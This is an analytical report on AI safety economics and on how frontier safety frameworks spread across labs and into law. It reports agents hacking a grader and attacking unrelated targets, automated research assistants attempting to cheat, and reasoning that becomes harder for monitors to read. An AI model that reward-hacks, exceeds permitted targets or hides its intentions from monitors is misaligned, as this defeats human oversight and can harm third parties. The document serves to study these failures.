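Anthropic says its ASL-3 safeguards, which include the classifiers, came at a reasonable cost. That is believable for the latest version but less clear for the version that took effect in May 2025, because Anthropic's own researchers later described the early costs as a limit on deployment. The company gives no total cost that includes staff time, security or lost customers.

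### Whether interpretability has improved products

The largest saving in the final classifier system came from a probe, a technique that Anthropic says builds on its interpretability research. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. As Claude produces each word or part of a word, its network calculates a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe turns these into a probability that the conversation is harmful:

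p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learned in training, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. During training, the probe averages its scores over neighbouring words, so that one odd word doesn't make a whole conversation look dangerous. The probe needs almost no extra computation because Claude has already calculated the activations to write its answer.

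Adding probes cut the system's compute use to about an eighth of the two-classifier version's. Cunningham and colleagues also found that probes and ordinary classifiers catch different attacks, so they work better together. Interpretability therefore seems to have improved a product by making its safeguard use less compute and less likely to annoy users, but it didn't make Claude better at science or programming. How much credit recent interpretability research deserves is debatable, because researchers have used simple probes like this since at least 2016.

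### AI systems as safety researchers

More capable models may help safety by doing some of the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early trial in which Claude looked for ways to use weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a wider set of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026).

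The ten target failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and concealing uncertainty. The models that Claude had to fix were small, with roughly two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, the experiment went as follows:

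1. Claude agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five other agents each chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it, before seeing any results.
3. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agents trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.
5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

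A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect safety score that it closed. If a model scored 0.6 before training and 0.9 afterwards, the method closed 0.3 of a gap of 0.4, or 75%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, which penalises uneven results. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. A clear drop in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions disqualified a method.

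Claude improved the models on all ten failures. The best-scoring methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten failures, and they submitted 30 ideas. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Only four of the seven had a human idea that both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

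Anthropic says it views these results "less as a direct comparison" and more as support for a way of working in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. Claude's result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. One of Anthropic's charts compares Claude's 85% on deception with the human proposals' average of 20%, but Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

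The study's findings on cost and supervision may matter more. Claude cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Giving Claude a human idea to start from made no clear difference to its results in 60 runs, half with such an idea and half without. If this holds for harder problems, a shortage of experienced safety researchers will matter less as models improve.

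Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus. Its method needed only about 2,000 training examples. But the test covered a limited set of failures, and Anthropic didn't check whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning, a serious omission given how much reasoning training weakened safety in earlier experiments.

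These results show that capable models can make some safety research much cheaper. Testing whether safety and capability are complements would require comparing weaker and stronger versions of Claude. All ten failures have benchmarks, so Claude could tell whether each attempt had worked. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly for this reason, and contrast them with problems such as finding information that a model has learned but doesn't reveal. Much capability research also has clear scores, so automation could speed it up more than it speeds up the hardest parts of alignment.

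The researchers also have to watch their automated assistants. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the assistants' work, or 2.4%. It could detect these attempts because Opus 4.8's intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models.

### When safety holds up a product

Anthropic calls the release conditions in its Responsible Scaling Policy a "forcing function" and credits them with pushing staff to develop better classifiers. When safety work isn't ready, it can hold up training and products, as it did at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning training after the Hugging Face attack, and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, according to press reports.

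People can cite these cases for either side. A model that fails its safety tests earns nothing, so alignment research is part of making a product that a lab can sell. But a pause delays the next model, and staff who are repairing safeguards can't spend that time on new capabilities. Both points are true, because the first compares OpenAI with a lab whose model passed the tests, and the second compares it with a lab that never ran them.

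Suppose a lab won't release a finished model until it passes an alignment test, and the model would earn $100 million a month. Researchers who get it through the test one month sooner earn the lab an extra $100 million. If the model were capable enough to earn $200 million a month, the same work would earn the lab an extra $200 million. Better capabilities raise the return on safety work, so the two are complements, even though the lab would have earned more in the short run by skipping the test.

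The result depends on the lab being willing to delay release. If it would have released the model anyway, the researchers' work adds nothing to its early revenue. The complementarity comes from the release rule, so a lab that weakens the rule also weakens its commercial reason to invest in safety. A law or a large customer can also create this pressure by requiring the test.

OpenAI's training pause followed a real attack, so it mainly shows that a safety failure can be expensive. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests, which is better evidence that a lab will give up a product because of a warning. Outsiders can't easily tell how much OpenAI gave up, since that depends on how well the model would have sold and how soon a replacement arrives.

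### Whether safety is keeping up

Safety research can improve and still fall behind capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that labs must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm has time to catch up. His first reason is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. His second is the Hugging Face attack, in which a large group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

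His argument depends on capability as well as misalignment. Little harm came of the attack, but he thinks more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. As a rough measure,

expected harm = chance of a serious failure × damage if it happens.

If a new model could do ten times as much damage as its predecessor, its chance of failing must fall to a tenth for the expected harm to stay the same. Even if a lab halved its models' failure rate every year, the expected harm would rise if the damage they could do more than doubled each year.

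Amodei says a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He is saying that more capable models make safety research more productive, but that the research still takes time. This fits OpenAI's claim that its best safety work came from its most capable models, though Amodei draws a much more cautious conclusion.

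He has commercial interests in the outcome. He says a coordinated slowdown would let the leading companies do this work without giving up their commercial advantage, which would suit a company near the front. But he also says that similar, less severe incidents happened at Anthropic, and the company's own investigation supports part of his case.

Anthropic found that a fault it calls biased reasoning had become less common in its successive released models, and it thinks changes to its reinforcement learning and alignment training are the likely cause. This is evidence of progress, and it goes against any simple claim that each new model is less safe than the last. However, Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed that its models could behave as badly as they did in the incidents. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model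 can't solve without going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

OpenAI reported a related problem with GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning was harder to monitor. Many safety checks, including the one that caught Claude cheating in the alignment experiments, rely on reading what a model writes while it works. If a model stops writing down its intentions, the same monitor will find fewer attempts to cheat, even if the model cheats just as often. A falling rate of detected bad behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the model's reasoning has also become harder to read. Labs can partly address this by planting known faults in test models and measuring how many their monitors catch.

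## When other firms adopted safety frameworks, and what prompted them

Frontier safety frameworks are the easiest practice to trace from one lab to another because companies publish and date them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, it wrote that the policy had encouraged other companies to adopt somewhat similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so "within a few months". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to a British government request in October 2023, Anthropic had already said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

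Anthropic published its safety framework before the other firms published theirs. In the same months, a research group was promoting such frameworks and governments were asking for them, so the order of publication alone doesn't show that Anthropic prompted the others.

### Who published, and when

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists twelve companies. The last two rows of this table are extra documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote to comply with new laws.

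| Company | Document | First published | Pledges and laws at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | White House voluntary commitments (July 2023); British request the same month |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | White House commitments; Bletchley summit just over |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | White House commitments; Seoul summit days away |
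| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Mid-2024 | Seoul commitments, which Magic joined after the summit |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Mid-2024 | Seoul commitments |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Seoul commitments, due that month |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | Seoul commitments, due that month |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Seoul commitments, due that month |
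| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Seoul commitments, due that month |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Seoul commitments, due that month |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft) | Seoul commitments, due that month |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Early 2025 | Seoul commitments |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | California's SB 53, days before it took effect |
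| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | SB 53 in force; EU fines due to start in August |

The date for OpenAI's second document comes from TensorFeed (2026), a little-known news site, so it is less certain than the others. The table also leaves out revisions, which are frequent. METR's *Published company policies* shows Anthropic's policy going from version 1.0 to 3.4 in under three years.

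Several companies promised a framework and didn't publish one, or made a looser promise:

| Company | Pledge | What it has published |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI | Seoul commitments | No framework |
| Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute | Seoul commitments | No framework |
| IBM | Seoul commitments | A summary of its existing AI governance |
| Samsung | Seoul commitments | A framework for AI that runs on devices |
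| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Chinese industry commitments (December 2024) | No framework |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until June 2026, still found no published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

### Did OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow Anthropic?

OpenAI published its safety framework about three months after Anthropic did. Google DeepMind followed about eight months after Anthropic, days before Google signed an international pledge to publish this kind of document.

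A second difficulty is that the idea wasn't only Anthropic's. METR says it introduced the concept in 2023, and according to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic developed its policy with METR. The group, then called ARC Evals, was also consulting several other parties about such policies. On 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's announcement, it set out its own version in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wanted outsiders to be able to criticise a developer's commitments and check that it was keeping them.

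If OpenAI and Google DeepMind learned the idea from METR, they might have written frameworks without Anthropic. But a proposal from a small research group is easy to put off, and Anthropic had shown that a company selling a frontier model could adopt a framework and stay in business. METR could cite that example in later conversations. Anthropic's influence is therefore hard to separate from METR's, and they probably deserve joint credit for whatever influence there was.

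The British government also asked AI companies for their safety policies as it prepared for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. CADE's *Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, among top AI firms sharing safety policies* dates the request to September, the month in which Anthropic published its own policy. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explains that the request covered nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling", a framework for managing risk as a company makes its models more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore had to write something on the subject by 27 October, whatever they thought of Anthropic's policy.

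The government published its own guidance at the same time. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the government's advice that companies define risk thresholds precisely enough for different observers to agree on whether a model has reached one. Companies, researchers and civil society had helped the government draw up this guidance, so some of it may have come from the labs themselves.

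The request also provides a rough test of its own importance, because several companies received it at once. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament names seven that answered: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same seven companies had signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July (Google signed for DeepMind). Their later records differ a lot:

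- Anthropic already had a framework.
- OpenAI published one within two months of the October deadline, and Google DeepMind within seven.
- Amazon, Meta and Microsoft took more than fifteen months.
- Inflection never published one.

If the request had been the main cause, Microsoft and Meta should have moved about as fast as OpenAI. They were slower, so something else must have made OpenAI and Google DeepMind move faster. These two were Anthropic's closest competitors, which fits the race-to-the-top explanation. They also had many researchers who already worried about catastrophic risks, some of whom had worked with Anthropic's founders. Shared professional norms would therefore produce the same pattern, and seven companies are far too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

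Some of the work was also under way before the frameworks appeared. In late October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI announced its Preparedness team and said it was writing a policy on developing models according to their risks. OpenAI could have started in response to Anthropic or been planning the team all summer, and only its internal records would show which. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) describes work that began with the White House commitments in July, including a larger red team (staff who attack the company's own models to find weaknesses). But Microsoft didn't publish a framework until 2025, so safety work doesn't automatically lead to a framework.

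If OpenAI or Google DeepMind had worked from Anthropic's safety policy, they might have copied something peculiar to it. Its most recognisable feature is a ladder of AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on), each with its own safeguards. Neither rival adopted the ladder. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical, and Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels for each type of risk. The three policies share the general scheme of thresholds and safeguards, but METR was recommending that scheme to everybody.

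The companies' frameworks match more closely in how they describe the person a model might help to build a weapon. In versions from 2025, Anthropic's threshold refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds" and OpenAI's to novices with "a basic relevant technical background". By then the companies had been reading each other's policies for more than a year and consulting many of the same experts. The similar wording is good evidence that they were part of the same discussion, but it doesn't show who started it.

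Anthropic also claims that some companies have built classifiers similar to its own to guard against bioweapons. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Adding safeguards is more impressive than publishing a policy, since safeguards cost money. But three labs with similarly capable models would face the same danger in the same year even without copying each other.

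Anthropic's claim is plausible for OpenAI and less so for Google DeepMind. Both adopted safety frameworks faster than other companies that received the British request, which suggests that something in addition to government pressure prompted them. Anthropic's example is a good candidate, though no public evidence shows that it was decisive.

### The Seoul deadline

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later, and the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had added the new names by 7 February 2025. The signatories promised to:

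- assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development and use;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it;
- explain what they would do if a model reached a threshold;
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below the thresholds.

They also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France, which Pistillo dates to 10 and 11 February 2025. The text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), let companies change their approach later if they publicly explained why. The commitments were voluntary, and the only consequence of missing the deadline was embarrassment.

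The deadline seems to have mattered a great deal. Bengio and colleagues report that companies announced over half of the first twelve frameworks in 2025. The table lists seven from that year, at least six of them announced in the month of the Paris summit. In the eight months before Seoul, only two companies had followed Anthropic. At that pace, two or three more would have published by early 2025, but nine did.

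Faster adoption alone wouldn't rule out imitation. When a practice spreads by copying, adoption often speeds up for a while because each new adopter gives the remaining firms another example. But a shared due date explains why adoption sped up in the same week for a social media company, a chip maker and an Abu Dhabi technology group, and copying does not.

METR's index already had at least eleven frameworks in March 2025, and it counted twelve in December. At most one new company published in the nine months after the deadline, although eight signatories still owed a framework. Companies had plenty of examples to copy during those months, but no new deadline was coming. This also suggests that the deadline prompted companies to publish more than other firms' examples did.

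All twelve companies had also signed the Seoul commitments. Three signatories had frameworks before the summit, and nine of the other seventeen published one afterward. That rate, just over half, is decent for a pledge without penalties but poor given that the pledge concerned catastrophic risk. The pledge may not have prompted all nine frameworks, since a company that already planned to write one would have been happy to promise it.

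European regulation is a competing explanation, alongside the Seoul commitments, for why companies adopted safety frameworks. The European Union was drafting its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI while companies were writing their frameworks. Pistillo, writing in January 2025, found that the second draft required companies to adopt a safety and security framework with essentially the same core elements. A company with European customers could see that it would soon need one, which may well have strengthened the case for a framework inside Microsoft or Amazon. The code explains the February date less well, because the European duties weren't due to start until August.

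So for the seven companies of 2025, the pledge explains the timing better than imitation of Anthropic does, but it explains less about where the content came from. Its promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't control is close to the pause commitment in Anthropic's original policy, and METR had proposed the same basic condition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) says the Seoul text probably came out of several rounds of negotiation with the companies before the summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed the pledge and already had policies to draw on.

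If that is how it happened, Anthropic's policy influenced Meta and Amazon indirectly, through a diplomatic text and a deadline. Two governments and a summit were needed, whereas a race to the top should have required only rivalry between the firms.

### Why Chinese companies are missing

Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments: Zhipu at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI later. None had published a framework by the end of 2025. This could be chance, since there were only three of them and several Western and Middle Eastern signatories also failed to publish. But the largest Chinese developers, which hadn't signed, didn't publish frameworks either.

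In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed safety commitments from a state-backed industry alliance. Zhang and colleagues quote pledges to conduct safety assessments before making models public, and to keep testing them afterwards with red teaming and alignment checks. Pistillo also cites a commitment to define "realistic safety risk baselines". An updated version in July 2025 called for stronger assessment of how people might abuse AI in frontier fields, and five more companies signed. These promises overlap with the Seoul commitments.

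China's closest equivalent to an Anthropic-style policy comes from a non-profit. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers to adopt. It has yellow lines, which call for more protection and oversight, and red lines, which can stop further development or release. One red line for biological risks is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful agents. The document clearly resembles the Western frameworks, which shows that the idea reached China. The lack of company frameworks there shows that knowing about the idea wasn't enough for companies to adopt it.

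Since August 2023, China has also required providers of public-facing generative AI that can shape public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A company that already submits its models to the state may see little reason to publish a separate safety policy. But much of the existing regulation concerns content and doesn't fill the gap on catastrophic risks. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results, and counts of published frameworks don't capture this kind of private testing.

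### What the new laws require

From 2025, governments began to make frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. The three main sets of rules are these:

| | EU Code of Practice and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers |
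| Framework | Supply one to the EU's AI Office, with measurable risk tiers | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year | Publish and follow one that describes tests and safeguards in detail |
| Urgent incidents | Two days for the most serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
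| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |

Signing the European code is voluntary, so the fines in that column are for breaking the AI Act itself. The code requires signatories to define at least one risk tier that their model hasn't reached yet, so that they plan for a more dangerous model than the one they are selling. Because companies send their frameworks to the AI Office, a company could meet the EU's requirements and still be missing from METR's index.

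California's revenue test, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes, spares smaller companies the duty to write a framework. If they train models above the computing threshold, they must still publish transparency reports and protect whistleblowers. Brookings estimates that SB 53's full requirements apply to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. (It also claims that no current model reaches the computing threshold, which would leave the law with no one to bind. Anthropic evidently disagrees, since it published a framework to comply.)

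California's attorney general enforces the law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer can be fined for violating its own framework, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes that it "may consider" a pause has promised almost nothing that a court could enforce. The law therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to make the framework vaguer, even though outsiders now have a reason to want it precise.

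Anthropic's solution was to have two documents. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. TensorFeed reports that Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy, and that OpenAI made a similar split in 2026. This lets a company promise more in the voluntary document than it would want to be legally bound by. The company can also probably weaken those promises without breaking the law, as long as the compliance document stays the same. Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy two months after introducing the compliance framework.

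### Why compliance says little about copying

Once a law requires companies to publish safety frameworks, an outsider can no longer infer much about a company's motives from the fact that it published one. Suppose that, without a law, a company influenced by Anthropic has a 60% chance of publishing a framework in a given year, and an uninfluenced company has a 20% chance. An outsider who sees a framework published should then triple the odds that Anthropic influenced the company (0.6/0.2). If a law raises the chances to 99% and 95%, the outsider should multiply those odds by only 1.04 (0.99/0.95). These numbers are invented, but any law that most companies obey will weaken the evidence in this way.

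The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European regulatory deadlines approached. This is consistent with a race to the top, in which rivals raise their standards together, but also with five companies preparing for the same regulators. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to check whether the companies promised anything the rules didn't require, especially something burdensome that a competitor had promised first.

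SB 53 didn't cause the first wave of frameworks either. All five companies that Brookings names had published theirs by February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law. But the law did change the consequences of withdrawing one. Under the Seoul commitments, Meta could have taken its framework down and accepted some bad press, but California now requires it to keep one in place and follow it.

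### How company policy may have shaped the laws

Anthropic has a better claim to influence than the adoption dates alone suggest. It says the principles behind its policy and others like it helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code. The resemblance is close. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it responds when a model reaches one. In 2023, hardly anyone outside a small group of researchers and companies thought about AI regulation in those terms.

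The history of California's SB 53 also supports the claim, because the state turned to something the large companies were already doing. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have created new liability for harms caused by AI and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for a report. SB 53 aims to carry out the report's recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it a flexible framework whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

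CSIS, a Washington think tank, found the same pattern across nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026. The most demanding American bills failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice passed. CSIS describes the process as a "complex coevolution" of governments and companies. Anthropic took part by endorsing SB 53 and publishing a model transparency framework for legislators while they were debating the main state bills.

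An early voluntary policy can help a law pass, because companies can't easily call a duty impossible once several of them have accepted it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the writer Holden Karnofsky made this argument for what he called if-then commitments, saying that voluntary adoption could serve as a prototype for regulation. On this view, Anthropic's policy mattered even if no competitor admired it, because it gave legislators a working example for a law that also covered companies that would never have copied a rival.

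Safety frameworks may have lowered legislators' ambitions in California as well as making some law possible. Companies lobby for rules they already meet, and a legislature that has just seen a stronger bill vetoed will accept a weaker one. SB 53 requires a company to say how it handles dangerous capabilities but leaves most of the substance to the company. A developer can therefore comply even if its framework contains no firm promise to pause, the commitment that would have been most demanding in Anthropic's original policy.

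CSIS reports that legislators also amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to hire third-party evaluators, then removed the requirement before the final vote. The first version of the RAISE Act included the same requirement, but after fierce opposition, the text the governor signed did not. California only requires large developers to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. Illinois went further in 2026 and approved SB 315, a law that requires third-party evaluation, so covered developers will need outside evaluators whether or not their rivals use them.

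## Scored comparisons of what firms promised and did

If governance spreads between labs in substance, the twelve published frameworks should contain similar obligations, and the companies should keep them. Researchers have compared and scored the frameworks to test whether the obligations are similar. Most of the evidence on whether companies keep their promises concerns an older set, which they made to the White House in 2023.

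### What most policies have in common

METR looked for nine elements in each of the twelve policies:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
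| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

By this count, the policies contain 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82%. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements, while Cohere's has only four. The policies also address similar dangers. Every policy except Cohere's covers biological weapons, and six cover AI that automates AI research.

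The least common element matters more than its place in the table suggests. If a company doesn't test a model thoroughly, the model may seem to be below a threshold it has already crossed, and the promised safeguards won't take effect.

METR's count shows whether a policy includes an element but not how much the company has promised. A vague sentence about oversight counts the same as naming the people responsible and explaining who can overrule them.

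### Scoring the commitments

Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies' policies in much more detail. They took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and turned them into 65 criteria in four groups:

- **Risk identification:** how the company looks for dangers and works out how they could cause harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and which measurable results would trigger safeguards.
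- **Risk treatment:** which safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process.

Each policy received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and firm promises ("we will") earned more than loose ones ("we may consider"). Some criteria count for more than others within a group, but each group makes up a quarter of the overall score. The first column of numbers below comes from METR's count, and the rest are Stelling's scores in per cent:

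| Company | Elements (of 9) | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33 | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 |
| G42 | 9 | 24 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 |
| Meta | 9 | 21 | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18 | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 |
| Amazon | 8 | 18 | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 |
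| xAI | 6 | 16 | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| Magic | 7 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Naver | 5 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 |
| Cohere | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| **Median** | 8.5 | 18 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 |

Companies with all nine elements scored from 18% to 34%. All twelve policies mention oversight, but seven scored zero on internal audit and eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. Nine address when or how often the company will test its models, but seven of the twelve scored 10% or less for committing to a regular schedule. Many companies seem to have adopted the headings of a framework with few specific duties under each.

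The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which Stelling and colleagues chose knowing that nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their practices. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it manages risk a third as well as an airline does. Comparing the companies with one another is more useful for judging whether one lab's governance spreads to others.

### What a company could gain by copying its peers

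Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve policies on each criterion. They averaged the highest score on each criterion using the usual weights.

The real scores of three companies on three governance criteria show how this works. For simplicity, each criterion here has the same weight:

| Criterion | Anthropic | G42 | Microsoft | Best of the three |
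|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive in charge of risk | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Management committee on risk | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Internal audit | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| **Average** | **33** | **47** | **25** | **72** |

Anthropic, the median of the three companies, scores 33%. If each company had copied the best practice on every line, all three would score 72%, 39 points above Anthropic's score.

A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve companies' public policies on each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

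The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest for governance, at 75% versus 20%. This is the best evidence in the study that copying has been limited, because governance should be the easiest part to copy. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and an AI company doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to set them up. Yet of the twelve companies, only G42 has a dedicated management committee on risk, and only Anthropic has a clear oversight body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

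Risk analysis has the smallest gap, with a ceiling of 39% and a median of 17%. This may be because companies had little to copy, not because they copied more. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for setting and measuring acceptable risk from AI may not exist yet. The search for unknown kinds of risk, which is part of risk identification, is an extreme case. No company scored above 10% on it, so copying the highest scorer would still have left every company at 10% or below.

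Ten of the twelve policies scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. METR's advice and the Seoul commitments both called for something similar, so these explanations could have spread without one lab copying another.

Good practice also comes from outside the leading labs. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Amazon, for example, gave the most detailed account of how it protects model weights. The leading labs may have missed useful ideas. Another possible explanation, which Stelling and colleagues also suggest, is that a company with weaker models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise soon.

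Scoring involves judgment, so the ceiling, as the highest of twelve scores, will sometimes reflect a score that is too generous. Suppose all twelve companies deserved 25% on a criterion, and the graders had a one-in-ten chance of mistakenly giving each of them 50%. The ceiling would then be 50% about 72% of the time. Errors of this size couldn't explain a 90% next to a row of zeros, as on risk committees. But that 90% belongs to G42, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The governance ceiling would probably be lower without G42.

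### How much the text can show

A high score shows that a company has described a process, not that the process is good. A company could define a clear threshold but set it too high to catch a dangerous model, or promise an outside audit but choose a weak auditor. The scores could also underrate a company that does more than it writes down. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

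Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better for helping companies learn than for letting outsiders hold them to account. This is partly because companies often promise to develop a safeguard later instead of saying what it will be. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was only 6%. Vague promises are hard to break, though companies may also be vague because nobody yet knows what will work.

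The final decision usually rests with the company's leaders. OpenAI's written policy describes a strong advisory group, for which the company scored 90%, but its leaders can make decisions without the group's participation. Even from a close reading of the policy, an outsider couldn't predict what OpenAI would do if the group objected to a valuable product.

### Whether the laggards are catching up

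The Future of Life Institute grades companies about twice a year on what they do as well as what they write. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies, with 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, whistleblowing and preparation for extreme risks. Seven outside experts gave letter grades on evidence collected up to 3 June, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades, using a scale on which a straight C is worth 2.0:

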